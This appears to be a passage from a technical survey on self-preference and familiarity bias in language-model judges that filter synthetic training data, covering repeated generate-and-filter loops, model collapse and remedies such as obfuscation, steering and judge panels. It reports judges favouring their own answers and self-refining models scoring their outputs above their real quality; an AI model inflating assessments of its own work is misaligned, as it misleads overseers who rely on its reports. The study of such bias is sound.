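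Familiarity did not make up for bad reasoning when Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on its own answers, keeping only those with a correct final result. Mistral scored 58.6% on the common-sense questions, compared with 68.0% after training on human answers. They found that many of the kept answers had reached the right option through unsound reasoning, which a filter that checks only the final answer can miss.

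These results concern text that is familiar to the student, but a judge with familiarity bias favours text that is familiar to itself. The bias selects text the student can learn from easily if the two models are the same, and otherwise only to the extent that their perplexities are correlated. In the earlier example with $b=0.5$ and 20% kept, the kept texts are 0.57 standard deviations more familiar to the judge. If the two models' familiarity has a correlation of 0.5, those texts are only about 0.29 standard deviations more familiar to the student, and the filter still loses the same amount of quality. A developer who wants data that suits the student can measure perplexity with the student directly.

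Factors other than perplexity also affect how well data suits a student. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on text that several models had generated without any prompt. The student gained most from its own text and next most from that of Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation. Text from Qwen3-8B helped less, although that model is more capable, and text from Llama-3.2-1B helped least and often did harm. A Llama student did no better with Qwen's text than with its own, so Qwen's text was not better in general.

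Alemohammad and colleagues then compared two sets of text, one by Qwen and one by Llama, that were almost equally probable to the Qwen student. The average negative log-probability per token was 9.10 for Qwen's text and 9.01 for Llama's, but only Qwen's text improved the student's reasoning. The researchers suggest that the student must be compatible with the source of its data, though they did not directly measure what makes the two compatible. This doesn't contradict the results on paraphrased answers, because these values correspond to a perplexity above 8,000, and no sensible filter would keep text that surprising. Among ordinary answers with a perplexity between 2 and 11, a student may still learn more from the predictable ones.

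Some developers use perplexity in the opposite way, treating the most predictable examples as ones the student has already learned. Ren and colleagues cite work that selects instruction data by using perplexity as a measure of difficulty, and *LegalOne* uses the least surprising legal texts as a proxy for what its model has seen. Dropping such texts counteracts a judge's familiarity bias. Suppose that the student and the judge find the same texts familiar, and that a developer removes the most familiar fifth of the pool before a judge with $b=0.5$ keeps the best quarter of the rest. The kept texts are then about as familiar as the original pool, whereas without the first step they would be 0.57 standard deviations more familiar. The average quality rises by slightly less, 1.08 standard deviations instead of 1.14.

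Such a filter could do more damage if predictable wording does not reliably show that a student has nothing left to learn. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model with 7 billion parameters, the developers sorted general text by vocabulary complexity and removed the most extreme texts, which were usually corrupted. They did not sort code and mathematics this way because they found that surface statistics there reflect standard boilerplate more than the difficulty of the reasoning. A short proof in ordinary words can be predictable token by token and still contain a step the student could not have found.

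## What happens when generation and filtering are repeated

A student model trained on filtered examples can become the next generator, writing new examples that a judge filters for another student. Without a filter, this loop tends to make models worse because each generation learns the mistakes of the last, a problem called model collapse. A judge can remove some of the mistakes, but it also applies the same preferences in every round, so a small shift in style after one round may grow. Researchers disagree about whether a biased judge corrects a model that learns from its own output or draws it towards the judge's preferences.

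### One judge over many rounds

Ferbach and colleagues describe the loop with a single update rule. Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that the model in round $t$ writes the output $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the reward, which can be a judge's score. The curator (a person or a judge) sees $K$ outputs and picks $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}.$$

The next model learns to reproduce the picks exactly. When $K$ is large, its probabilities are

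$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}\left[e^{r(y)}\right]}.$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from that scaling, $t$ rounds multiply the original probability of each output by $e^{t\,r(x)}$, so a constant difference in reward compounds.

Suppose a model's answers are all equally correct, but half are in stock phrases and half in unusual wording, and the judge gives stock phrases a reward 0.2 higher. Given one answer of each kind, the judge would pick the one in stock phrases 55% of the time. The table shows how the share of answers in stock phrases grows. In the last column, a third of each training set comes from the loop, and the rest is real data split evenly between the two styles.

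| Round | Many candidates per pick | Two candidates per pick | Many candidates, two-thirds real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| 3 | 65% | 57% | 52% |
| 10 | 88% | 73% | 52% |
| 20 | 98% | 88% | 52% |

In the long run, unusual wording disappears. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards with an upper limit. Each round raises the average of $e^{r}$ as long as the rewards vary, and because that average cannot rise forever, the variance must shrink to zero. The model ends up writing only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as at the start. In the limit, the size of the judge's bias does not matter, because any consistent difference in reward between two equally good answers eventually removes the one with the lower reward.

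With a fixed pass mark and a consistent judge, the drift stops after the first round, which removes everything below the mark. If the verdicts are noisy, the drift continues. For example, if correct answers in stock phrases pass 90% of the time and correct answers in unusual wording pass 80% of the time, the share of answers in stock phrases grows from 50% to 76% in ten rounds.

Repeated generation and filtering can also gradually change a trait that the reward does not measure. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier labelled with high confidence. The reward did not explicitly favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily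 more uneven. A judge that can predict some kinds of text more easily than others could shift a training set in the same way.

Real data limits the drift. If curated outputs make up a share $s$ of each training set, the rule becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x)=s\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)+(1-s)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the real data and $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which curation raises or lowers the frequency of $x$. If $s<1/K$ and the loop starts from $p_{\text{ref}}$, the distance from the real data, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, never exceeds $\log\frac{1-s}{1-Ks}$. The bound follows from the limit mentioned earlier, that one round of picking from $K$ outputs makes none of them more than $K$ times as common. With four candidates and a curated share of one sixth, no output ever becomes more than 2.5 times as common as in the real data. The condition is strict,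 though, since with four candidates the curated share must stay below a quarter.

When Ferbach and colleagues made a third of the training images synthetic, the ten classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose before levelling off. This is the most encouraging result for developers who mix filtered examples with real ones, but it depends on the real data having the desired balance.

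### A judge with the wrong idea of the truth

In that model the reward defines what is good, so the judge cannot be wrong. Yi and colleagues separate the judge's reward from what is good. Their model estimates the coefficients $\theta^\star$ of a linear regression, $y=x^\top\theta^\star+\text{noise}$, starting with an estimate from a small set of real data. In each round it generates new values of $y$, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the model re-estimates the coefficients from only the accepted points.

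The verifier has its own idea of the coefficients, $\theta_c$, and accepts a point if

$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\lVert x\rVert+\sigma_c.$$

Here $r$ is the verifier's tolerance and $\sigma_c$ is an allowance for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$. The model receives only the verifier's yes or no, not $\theta_c$.

Rejections still carry information. If the model's estimate is too high, most of its generated values are too high as well, and the verifier rejects the most extreme of them. The average of the accepted values is lower, so the next estimate moves down. Yi and colleagues split the expected squared error after one round into three parts:

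- Synthetic variance comes from the random choice of generated points and shrinks as their number grows.
- Verification variance is what remains of the original estimate's random error. With enough real data it is smaller than before, because the verifier has pulled unlucky estimates back.
- Verification bias is the shift that the verifier's own error introduces.

One round of generation and filtering helps when it reduces variance by more than it adds bias. Even with a perfect verifier and unlimited generated data, one round does not reach the truth, because part of the original random error remains after each round.

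Over many rounds the estimate follows

$$\hat\theta^{k+1}=T(\hat\theta^k)+\eta_{k+1},$$

where $\eta_{k+1}$ is sampling noise and $T$ is a contraction, a mapping that brings every estimate closer to a fixed point by at least a constant proportion. The fixed point is $\theta_c$, the verifier's idea of the truth. If the number of accepted points keeps growing, the noise fades and the estimate converges to $\theta_c$. A stricter verifier gets the model there sooner but does not change the destination. Without a verifier, $T$ leaves the estimate where it is, so extra data can prevent the error from growing but cannot reduce it.

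The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. A model estimates one quantity, and its first estimate is right on average, with a random error of 1. Each round moves the estimate 30% of the remaining distance toward the judge's value, with negligible sampling noise. The total error is the root mean square distance from the truth.

| Round | Random error left | Average shift, judge off by 0.5 | Total error, judge off by 0.5 | Total error, judge off by 1.2 |
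|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Limit | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

The judge that is off by 0.5 roughly halves the model's error, with most of the gain in the first three rounds. The error is lowest in round 5 and then rises slightly. The judge that is off by 1.2 also helps at first but eventually leaves the model worse than it began. In the long run, a biased judge improves a model only if the judge's error is smaller than the model's initial error.

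A developer who used the same judge to measure progress would not see the error start to rise. Measured from the judge's value, the error falls by 30% in every round with either judge. By round 10, the error measured with the judge that is off by 0.5 would be about 0.03, while the true error would be 0.49.

Yi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where a regression with a biased verifier settled at the verifier's value over 60 rounds. They also tested an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. In each round, a second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, kept the 10% it rated most realistic. After 40 rounds the generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Filtering networks trained on fewer real digits brought smaller gains, and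 the weakest made the generator worse. Filtering also tended to remove digits that were harder to generate, which reduced variety.

Their test on text provides less evidence about judges, because its filter compared summaries with human references and so had no bias toward model-written text to pass on. A small language model, SmolLM2-135M, summarised news over 15 rounds, and the researchers kept the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, but it barely changed without the filter.

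### Why an imperfect judge can be enough

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about imperfect verifiers. In their setting, a generator labels examples as one of two classes and gets a fraction $p$ of the labels wrong. The verifier accepts a correct label with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, a student trained on the accepted labels becomes perfectly accurate if

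$$p<p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

and perfectly wrong if $p$ is above $p_\star$. The condition says that correct labels must outnumber wrong ones among those accepted, since with unlimited data the student learns whichever is more common. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones has a $p_\star$ of 0.75, so it can rescue a generator that is wrong more often than right. Without a filter, $p_\star$ is 0.5.

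This result is compatible with a model drifting towards the verifier's mistakes. Random mistakes by a verifier are harmless if correct labels keep their majority, but systematic mistakes can produce a wrong majority on one kind of question. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones on questions where the correct answer uses unfamiliar wording. For those questions, $p_\star$ would be one third, and a generator that is wrong 40% of the time would teach the student the wrong answers. The judge's average acceptance rates could still look good. Feng's theorem also covers only one round, so it does not show how far these errors would spread if the student became the next generator.

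Even a perfect judge can correct a model slowly. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study a regression in which the verifier knows the true value and accepts any generated value within a distance $\delta$ of it. The model adds random noise of size $\tilde\sigma$ to its predictions, much as a language model samples different answers to the same question. If $\delta$ is small enough compared with the noise, the part of the squared error that comes from the first estimate shrinks in every round to at most

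$$\frac{2}{9}\left(\frac{\delta}{\tilde\sigma}\right)^4$$

of its previous size. Halving the tolerance makes this factor sixteen times smaller. A residual error remains because each round has a limited number of accepted examples. If the tolerance is wide compared with the noise, cutting the error by a given proportion takes a number of rounds that grows with $(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^2$.

The result depends on the model producing varied answers. When its answers vary little compared with its errors, a strict filter mostly accepts answers to questions the model already handles well, and the student learns little about its weak points. Sheen and Zhou tested one round on real data, with a simple model that predicted how similar people would rate two sentences. Error was lowest at an intermediate tolerance and an intermediate level of noise. A lack of variety or an overly strict filter can also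 stop a loop from improving, so a lack of improvement does not mean that the judge is biased.

### Several models and several judges

Models also learn from one another's output, for instance when text from one model ends up in another's training data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that learn from each other's output in every round. When a single model learns only from its own output, more curation always brings it closer to the curators' preferences, but with two models, more curation can move a model further from them.

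In a simplified version of their example, one model writes captions and another draws images from them. Captions have two features, and the curators' reward counts only the first. The curators' picks raise the first feature by 1 and happen to lower the second by 1. The image model turns each unit of the second feature into 1.5 units of the first, and the caption model then learns from the images. Lowering the second feature by 1 therefore lowers the first by 1.5, so the caption model's reward ends 0.5 below where it started.

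The original example gives the same result of −0.5 but uses less realistic numbers. With those numbers, repeated retraining would push the two models away from the balance point, because one feedback loop multiplies deviations by about −1.64 each time. A simulation in the same paper is better evidence. Curating one model's data helped both models when the link between them was weak, but helped that model and harmed the other when the link was strong. A developer who tests a judge only on their own pipeline would not see this harm.

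Using two judges can keep a model from collapsing onto one taste. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) change the rule of Ferbach's model so that each pick follows one reward with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$. If the two rewards favour different outputs, the model keeps writing both kinds. The share $a$ that goes to the favourites of the first reward eventually stays within

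$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1}\le a\le\frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}.$$

$\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ limit how much each reward also favours the other's best outputs. With $q=0.5$ and both limits at 0.2, the share stays between 37.5% and 62.5%. If both limits are 0.5 or more, this range is no longer guaranteed.

Two language-model judges may well share the same preferences. On product descriptions, models from different developers mostly preferred the same model-written text, so alternating between them would add little protection. Judges with different preferences would keep more variety in the data, but the loop would still keep any kind of wrong answer that both judges overrate.

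### Models that judge themselves

In Yi's model, a verifier helps by adding knowledge that the generator lacks. A generator that judges its own output adds none, at least if it judges exactly as it writes. The verifier's value is then the same as the generator's first estimate, so nothing in the loop moves the generator away from its initial error.

Feng and colleagues found that a model's own probabilities can be of little help in choosing among its answers. They trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix, and had it produce 50 candidate solutions per problem. On 60.4% of the problems, at least one candidate was within 1% of the right answer. But the candidate with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one most familiar to the model, was right only 19.2% of the time, slightly less often than when the model wrote a single answer (20.2%).

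In a second experiment, which turned out differently, Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 7B summarise news articles, then trained it again on the summaries that were most predictable to it. The retrained model did better than the original. Training on the summaries that were most predictable to Llama 3, a stronger model, helped no more than training on a random selection. They attribute the gain partly to articles the model had not seen in training, and partly to self-selection favouring examples that are easy to learn. Both explanations suggest that the gain might not continue if the process were repeated on the same articles.

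In their 2024 paper *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu and colleagues studied self-refinement, in which a model writes an answer, then repeatedly criticises and rewrites it without being retrained. They tested six language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, on translation, constrained writing and mathematical reasoning. They measured bias mainly by how far a model's score for its own output exceeded a reference score. All six models were biased, and refinement increased the bias. The texts became more fluent and easier to understand, but the models' scores rose faster than the quality. Larger models were less biased, and accurate external feedback reduced the bias.

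This is close to what the theory predicts when a model improves its answers by its own standard, although the model's weights do not change. However, the measure does not separate self-preference from general leniency.

Self-rewarding training changes the model's weights. In the 2024 version by Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B wrote new prompts, answered each one four times and scored its own answers with a rubric. It then learned to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. Over two rounds, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from about 10% to about 20%, and its agreement with human rankings of answers improved slightly.

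These gains are hard to explain if self-judgment adds no knowledge. A model may be better at recognising good answers than at writing them. But a model from the GPT-4 family decided the wins on AlpacaEval, and the average answer more than doubled in length over the same rounds. If the GPT-4 judge and the self-judging model both prefer long answers, some of the improvement is a shift towards their shared preference. The self-judging model's higher agreement with people suggests that this preference isn't the whole explanation, though that agreement measures the model's judging and not its answers.

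### Where real pipelines depart from the theory

Yi and colleagues assume that the truth always lies within the verifier's tolerance. A judge that rates sound legal arguments as wrong because their wording is unusual breaks this assumption, at least for those arguments. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that language may have no single "true model" to converge to, so the distance from the truth in their equations has no exact counterpart for text.

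The theory also assumes that each student reproduces the kept examples exactly. Real students start from a large model and train briefly on new data, and in the experiments on hidden preferences, one round often passed on only a small part of the judge's preference. Real drift is therefore probably slower than in the first table. It may also spread to subjects that were never filtered, because a language model can carry a habit from one subject to another, whereas selection in Ferbach's model only changes how often an output appears. For example, a student that learned stock phrases from filtered maths answers might use them in unfiltered legal answers.

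Most proofs assume the judge stays the same. In self-rewarding training, however, the judge changes with the generator, and developers who use a separate judge may replace it when a better one appears. A new judge with different errors could undo some of the old one's bias by moving the fixed point, though one from the same family might move it very little.

The theorems describe the limit of many rounds, but many pipelines run only one to three. After three rounds in the first illustration, the favoured wording accounted for 65% of the answers, far from total dominance. In the second, filtering with the moderately biased judge was still reducing the total error after three rounds. But rounds add up if a developer trains each new release on the filtered output of the previous one, so three rounds per release become nine over three releases.

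## What reduces the bias and what each remedy leaves

A judge's bias can build up over several rounds of training, so even a partial remedy is useful. How much bias a remedy removes depends on the cause. Hiding who wrote an answer should help if judges favour text they recognise, but not if they favour a line of reasoning that stays the same when the answer is reworded. Researchers have tested most remedies on pairs of answers or on rankings of models, and rarely on filters.

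### Hiding who wrote an answer

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, start from the view that judges favor their own answers because they recognize them. Five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3, answered 2,086 multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, giving an option and a short reason. The models then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one option was correct. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped verdicts that changed with the order. When a judge's own answer was wrong, its tendency to claim an answer as its own correlated at 0.63 with its tendency to prefer that answer.

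Another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms to make the answer harder to recognise. The table shows the effect on four judges that the researchers added later.

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong, before and after | Own answer correctly identified, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% / 33.5% | 8.3% / 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% / 32.2% | 67.0% / 65.9% |
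| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% / 31.4% | 76.2% / 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% / 63.9% | 46.2% / 42.8% |

All four judges improved, but self-recognition explains the pattern poorly. Mistral Small gained most, although it hardly ever identified its own answer and its recognition barely changed. Familiarity would also explain the gains. Mahbub and Feng chose small word changes because detectors of machine-written text rely on them, since such changes affect a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it. Replacing two words with synonyms therefore makes the judge's own answer less predictable to it and harder to recognise. They also checked that the swaps left quality intact. Judges reacted less to the same changes in other models' answers, and 30 annotators found no difference in quality across 500 examples.

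The swap makes the judge less likely to choose its own answer, even when that answer is right. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three. It fell most for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges that defended its own mistakes most often. Roytburg and colleagues also reran this experiment with their control for general judging errors. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B voted for their own wrong answers 6.5 and 7.6 points less often than for other models' wrong answers, so they had no self-preference to remove. Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own by 6.5 points.

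Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer. Recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. They conclude that once the styles match, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. A judge might also weaken an argument it disagrees with while paraphrasing it, which would have the same effect. To compare the influence of style and agreement, they swapped the reasons given for the two options. The three stronger judges chose the other model's correct option more often when it came with an explanation in their own words, so style still affected their choices.

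On programming tasks, a separate model restyled the judge's code without changing the code's output. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy against GPT-3.5's correct solutions rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, though the percentages imply only about 22 problems. However, its recognition of its own code did not fall. A developer could have an unrelated model rewrite every candidate before the filter judges it, then train on the originals. In the DBG experiments as well, rewriting both answers reduced the preference but did not remove it. Rewriting can also introduce errors.

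### Correcting for predictable text

Wataoka and colleagues propose a remedy for familiarity bias that they did not test. Several judges score each text, and a judge's score gets less weight when the text is especially predictable to that judge. Suppose three judges have perplexities of 2, 4 and 4 for an answer and score it 9, 7 and 7. If each judge's weight is proportional to its perplexity, the weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the average score falls from 7.67 to 7.4.

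Weighting judges by perplexity corrects only the differences between them. If three judges all have a perplexity of 2 for an answer, their weights are equal and any inflated score stays. Perplexities also differ between models for reasons unrelated to preference, such as how each model splits words into tokens, so a developer would have to put them on a common scale first. Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Predictability also doesn't explain all of the bias, at least for code, since Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even among the answers that were most predictable to the judges.

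A developer with a single judge could instead subtract the part of the score that perplexity predicts. But without gold labels, this also removes the part of the preference for familiar text that reflects higher quality. In the earlier scoring model with $b=0.5$ and a correlation of 0.5 between quality and familiarity, the score rises by 1.0 for each unit of familiarity, half from bias and half from quality. If the developer subtracted all of it, filtering would no longer change average familiarity, but average quality would rise by only 1.05 standard deviations, compared with 1.24 with the uncorrected judge.

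Ohi and colleagues use human scores to find the cases where the judge's error is most closely tied to the probability of the text, then put these cases in the judge's prompt as examples. They report that this reduced the bias and improved evaluation on both of their tasks, data-to-text generation and grammatical error correction. The examples come from the task itself, so a developer would need a new set for each kind of text.

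### Breaking one verdict into several

Yang and colleagues assume that one impression, such as familiar formatting, can influence a judge's whole verdict. Their judge must pick the better of two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins at least three of the five dimensions wins the comparison.

The researchers tried this on four judges that strongly favoured their own answers, and the bias fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9, so the reduction for the other three judges (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models) must have averaged only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers computed the overall figure. Asking the judges to reason before giving a single verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly.

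The measurement has two weaknesses. First, Yang and colleagues describe the standard method once as a direct choice between two answers and once as separate scores for each, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from splitting the verdict and how much from changing its format. Second, a judge that became less consistent on close pairs would look less biased, and their check that judges still recognised much better answers would not detect this.

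Scoring each dimension separately guards against a single impression raising every mark, which can happen when a judge gives several marks in one reply. But the judge's preferences can still affect each mark. Judgments of clarity and depth can depend on taste, and a judge that misreads a problem the same way an answer does will probably favor that answer on accuracy too.

### Changing the judge's internal activations

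In an earlier paper, *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Roytburg and several of the same colleagues try to alter the preference inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers collect prompts on which the judge gives an unbiased verdict and prompts on which it gives a biased one, and record the activations at the last ten tokens. The average difference between the two groups is a steering vector,

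$$v_L=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\left(h_L^{+}(x)-h_L^{-}(x)\right),$$

where $h_L^{+}$ and $h_L^{-}$ are the activations at layer $L$ for the unbiased and the biased case in each pair $x$, and $X$ is the set of pairs. When the judge later compares two answers, the researchers add a multiple of $v_L$ to its activations. They also tried learning the vector by gradient descent. Neither version requires retraining the judge.

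Steering assumes that self-preference corresponds to one direction in the judge's activations, but not that recognition or familiarity causes it. *Breaking the Mirror* reports in its abstract that steering deters the bias in up to 97% of cases, but that the same vectors make the judge unstable when its own answer is better. Mahbub and Feng take the results to mean that steering reversed about half of the correct decisions. The two figures they quote, 0.47% and 0.93%, fit that reading only if they are proportions mistakenly written with percent signs.

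Steering can do more harm than good even if it reverses only a small share of a judge's correct votes. Suppose a strong judge votes for its own answer in 100 pairs and is right in 95 of them. If steering corrects all five mistakes but reverses a tenth of the correct votes, the judge makes nine or ten errors instead of five. Steering also requires access to the judge's weights, which rules out most commercial models. In their later study, Roytburg and colleagues warn that such remedies may act on a judge's general errors unless researchers first separate those errors from self-preference.

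### Pulling judges towards their consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, correct the scores after the judge has voted. Their method uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which every model has a rating that changes after each comparison:

$$R_i\leftarrow R_i+K(r-\hat p).$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the judge prefers model $i$'s answer and 0 if it does not, $\hat p$ is the probability that $r = 1$ given the current ratings, and $K$ sets the size of the rating change. A small neural network takes both answers and the judge's own answer to the same question as input, then sets $K$ for that comparison and replaces $r$ with a value between 0 and 1. For example, if two models have equal ratings and $K$ is 32, a vote raises the winner's rating by 16. If the network lowers $K$ to 16 and $r$ to 0.6, the rating rises by 1.6.

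The researchers train the network, without human labels, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges. On the researchers' own test set, judges had rated their own answers from 21% below to 56% above the average of the other judges. After correction, the range was from 15% below to 4% above, so the method removed most of the overrating but little of the underrating.

The network was trained to make judges agree, so a smaller difference between them doesn't show that the ratings are more accurate. The correlation with human rankings is better evidence, and it rose from 0.65 to 0.81 on 100 new prompts. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a preference, such as for long answers, the method may strengthen it. The method can also make the best judges slightly worse by pulling them towards the others. Because a filter needs a verdict on each example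 rather than a rating of each model, a developer would have to use the network's corrected votes directly, which the study did not test.

### Judges from other families

A simpler remedy is to use a judge unrelated to the model that generated the data. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, ranked GPT models slightly higher and Claude models lower than people did. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reduced this bias and brought the rankings closer to human ones. Pombal and colleagues also found that using several judges reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

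Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, rank models on a custom task with judges from several developers, and exclude any judge from the same developer as the model it is scoring. The exclusions changed no ranking and moved no score by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers take as evidence that their mixed panel was already robust. They also measured how much GPT-4o mini favoured its own family, and found effects of +0.04, −0.04 and −0.04 in three subjects. These figures are weak evidence about other judges, because the test used 40 questions per subject and only one judge whose family was among the candidates. In a filter, the rule would need to exclude the generator's family, including any model whose text the generator learned from.

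A panel works well when its members' biases offset each other. In *CoEval*, one judge tended to score longer answers lower (a correlation of −0.18 with length) and another tended to score them higher (+0.23), and the panel's average score was almost unrelated to length. The system can also give more weight to judges that agree with the others. This kept the scores accurate when the researchers added six judges that scored at random. But when a panel had five judges with the same systematic error and four good ones, the five became the consensus and the ranking of models reversed.

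Averaging several judges does not remove a taste that all language models share, because every judge on the panel has it. In the earlier scoring model with $b=0.5$, averaging three judges that share the bias but have independent noise increases the gain in quality from 1.14 to 1.21 standard deviations. It also increases the gain in familiarity from 0.57 to 0.61, because averaging cancels the noise and leaves the shared taste. Averaging does shrink a preference that only one judge has. If one of three judges adds 0.2 standard deviations to its own model's texts, the bonus in the average is only 0.07, and those texts make up about 53% of the top tenth instead of 59%. *CoEval* chooses judges that agree with one another to make its panel more reliable, but this may also select judges with the same taste.

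### Evidence from outside the judge

Tests and answer keys check results without relying on a judge's preferences. Where a developer can use them, the judge only has to assess the reasoning behind correct results.

When generated text is based on a document, the document can serve as evidence for checking it. The pipeline in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* stores the source passage with every generated example, and each example must pass two gates. One breaks the answer into claims and checks them against the passage. The other scores how well the answer follows the instruction, without seeing the source.

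The researchers tested the gates on 3,507 replies with known labels for faithfulness to their source. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful replies a gate catches with the share of its rejections that are right (1 is perfect).

| What the judge used | 14B judge | 27B judge | 35B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact source passage | 0.494 | 0.594 | 0.614 |
| A passage found by search | 0.514 | 0.573 | 0.590 |
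| One overall judgment | 0.489 | 0.569 | 0.599 |
| A general quality score, without the source | 0.291 | 0.185 | 0.184 |

The general score did worst, letting through only 14% to 45% of the faithful replies. A larger judge didn't help. Giving the judge the exact passage made a large difference compared with giving it no source, but only a small one compared with a single overall judgment. The best gate still made many mistakes.

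On newly generated data, the two gates mostly rejected different examples. With the largest generator, 8.5% of examples failed only the source check, 36.6% failed only the quality score, and 17.8% failed both. The researchers had planted faults in about 20% of the examples, so at least 40% of the data had no planted fault but failed a gate anyway. Some of these examples were probably bad for other reasons. Others may be sound answers that the judge scored too low, and the source check cannot restore them because an example has to pass both gates.

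With filtering, the student's overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L) rose only slightly, from 0.523 to 0.539 with the smallest generator and from 0.573 to 0.576 with the largest, and the researchers say differences this small may be noise. Generators, judges and student all came from the Qwen3 family, so the study cannot show what an unrelated judge would have kept. The pipeline also rewrites and resubmits examples that fail the quality score, which keeps more data but could move the text towards the judge's preferences.

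People can check any kind of text, but they cost more. Yang and colleagues estimate that having three annotators score 2,000 answers would cost $5,000 to $7,500, compared with $78 for two language models. That makes human review too expensive for a large pool, but still possible for a sample.

### The remedies compared

The figures in this table measure different things, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable across rows.

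| Remedy | Assumed cause | Reported effect | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words in the judge's answer | Recognition | 3 to 7 points more correct verdicts when the judge's answer was wrong | Agreement with its own reasoning; some correct answers lose |
| Weighting judges by perplexity | Familiarity | Not tested | Text that all the judges find familiar |
| Choosing separately on five dimensions | One impression that influences the whole verdict | 31.5% less self-preference on average | Most of the bias in three of the four judges |
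| Steering activations | A direction inside the model | Deters the bias in up to 97% of cases | Unstable verdicts when the judge's answer is better |
| Correcting towards a consensus (UDA) | Preferences that differ between judges | Largest overrating falls from 56% to 4% | Shared preferences, and most underrating |
| Excluding the generator's family (*CoEval*) | Self-preference and family preference | Scores change by at most 0.016 | Shared taste |
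| Checking against the source | Judging without evidence | F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.18 for a general score | Taste in any quality score used alongside it |
| Tests and answer keys | Any bias about correctness | Replace the judge's verdict on the result | Unsound reasoning, and texts no program can check |

### An audit for a filter's owner

A developer can look for the bias without knowing its cause. The four-step audit below requires saving rejected examples, recording which model wrote each one, and using the judge's own probabilities or those of a closely related open model. The numbers in the example are invented.

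Suppose generators A and B each write 10,000 answers, and the judge is from the same model family as A. The filter accepts 76% of A's answers and 57% of B's.

**Logging acceptance by generator.** The 19-point gap may reflect a real difference in quality, so the developer looks at 2,000 answers that can be checked against an answer key.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
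| Correct | 800 | 700 |
| Correct answers accepted | 720 (90%) | 525 (75%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 (20%) | 45 (15%) |
| All answers accepted | 76% | 57% |

If the judge had treated B's answers as it treated A's, it would have accepted 90% of the 700 correct ones and 20% of the 300 wrong ones, or 69% in all. So about 7 of the 19 points come from A's higher accuracy, and the other 12 come from the judge treating equally correct answers differently. Some of those 12 points could still reflect differences that the answer key doesn't cover, such as a clearer explanation.

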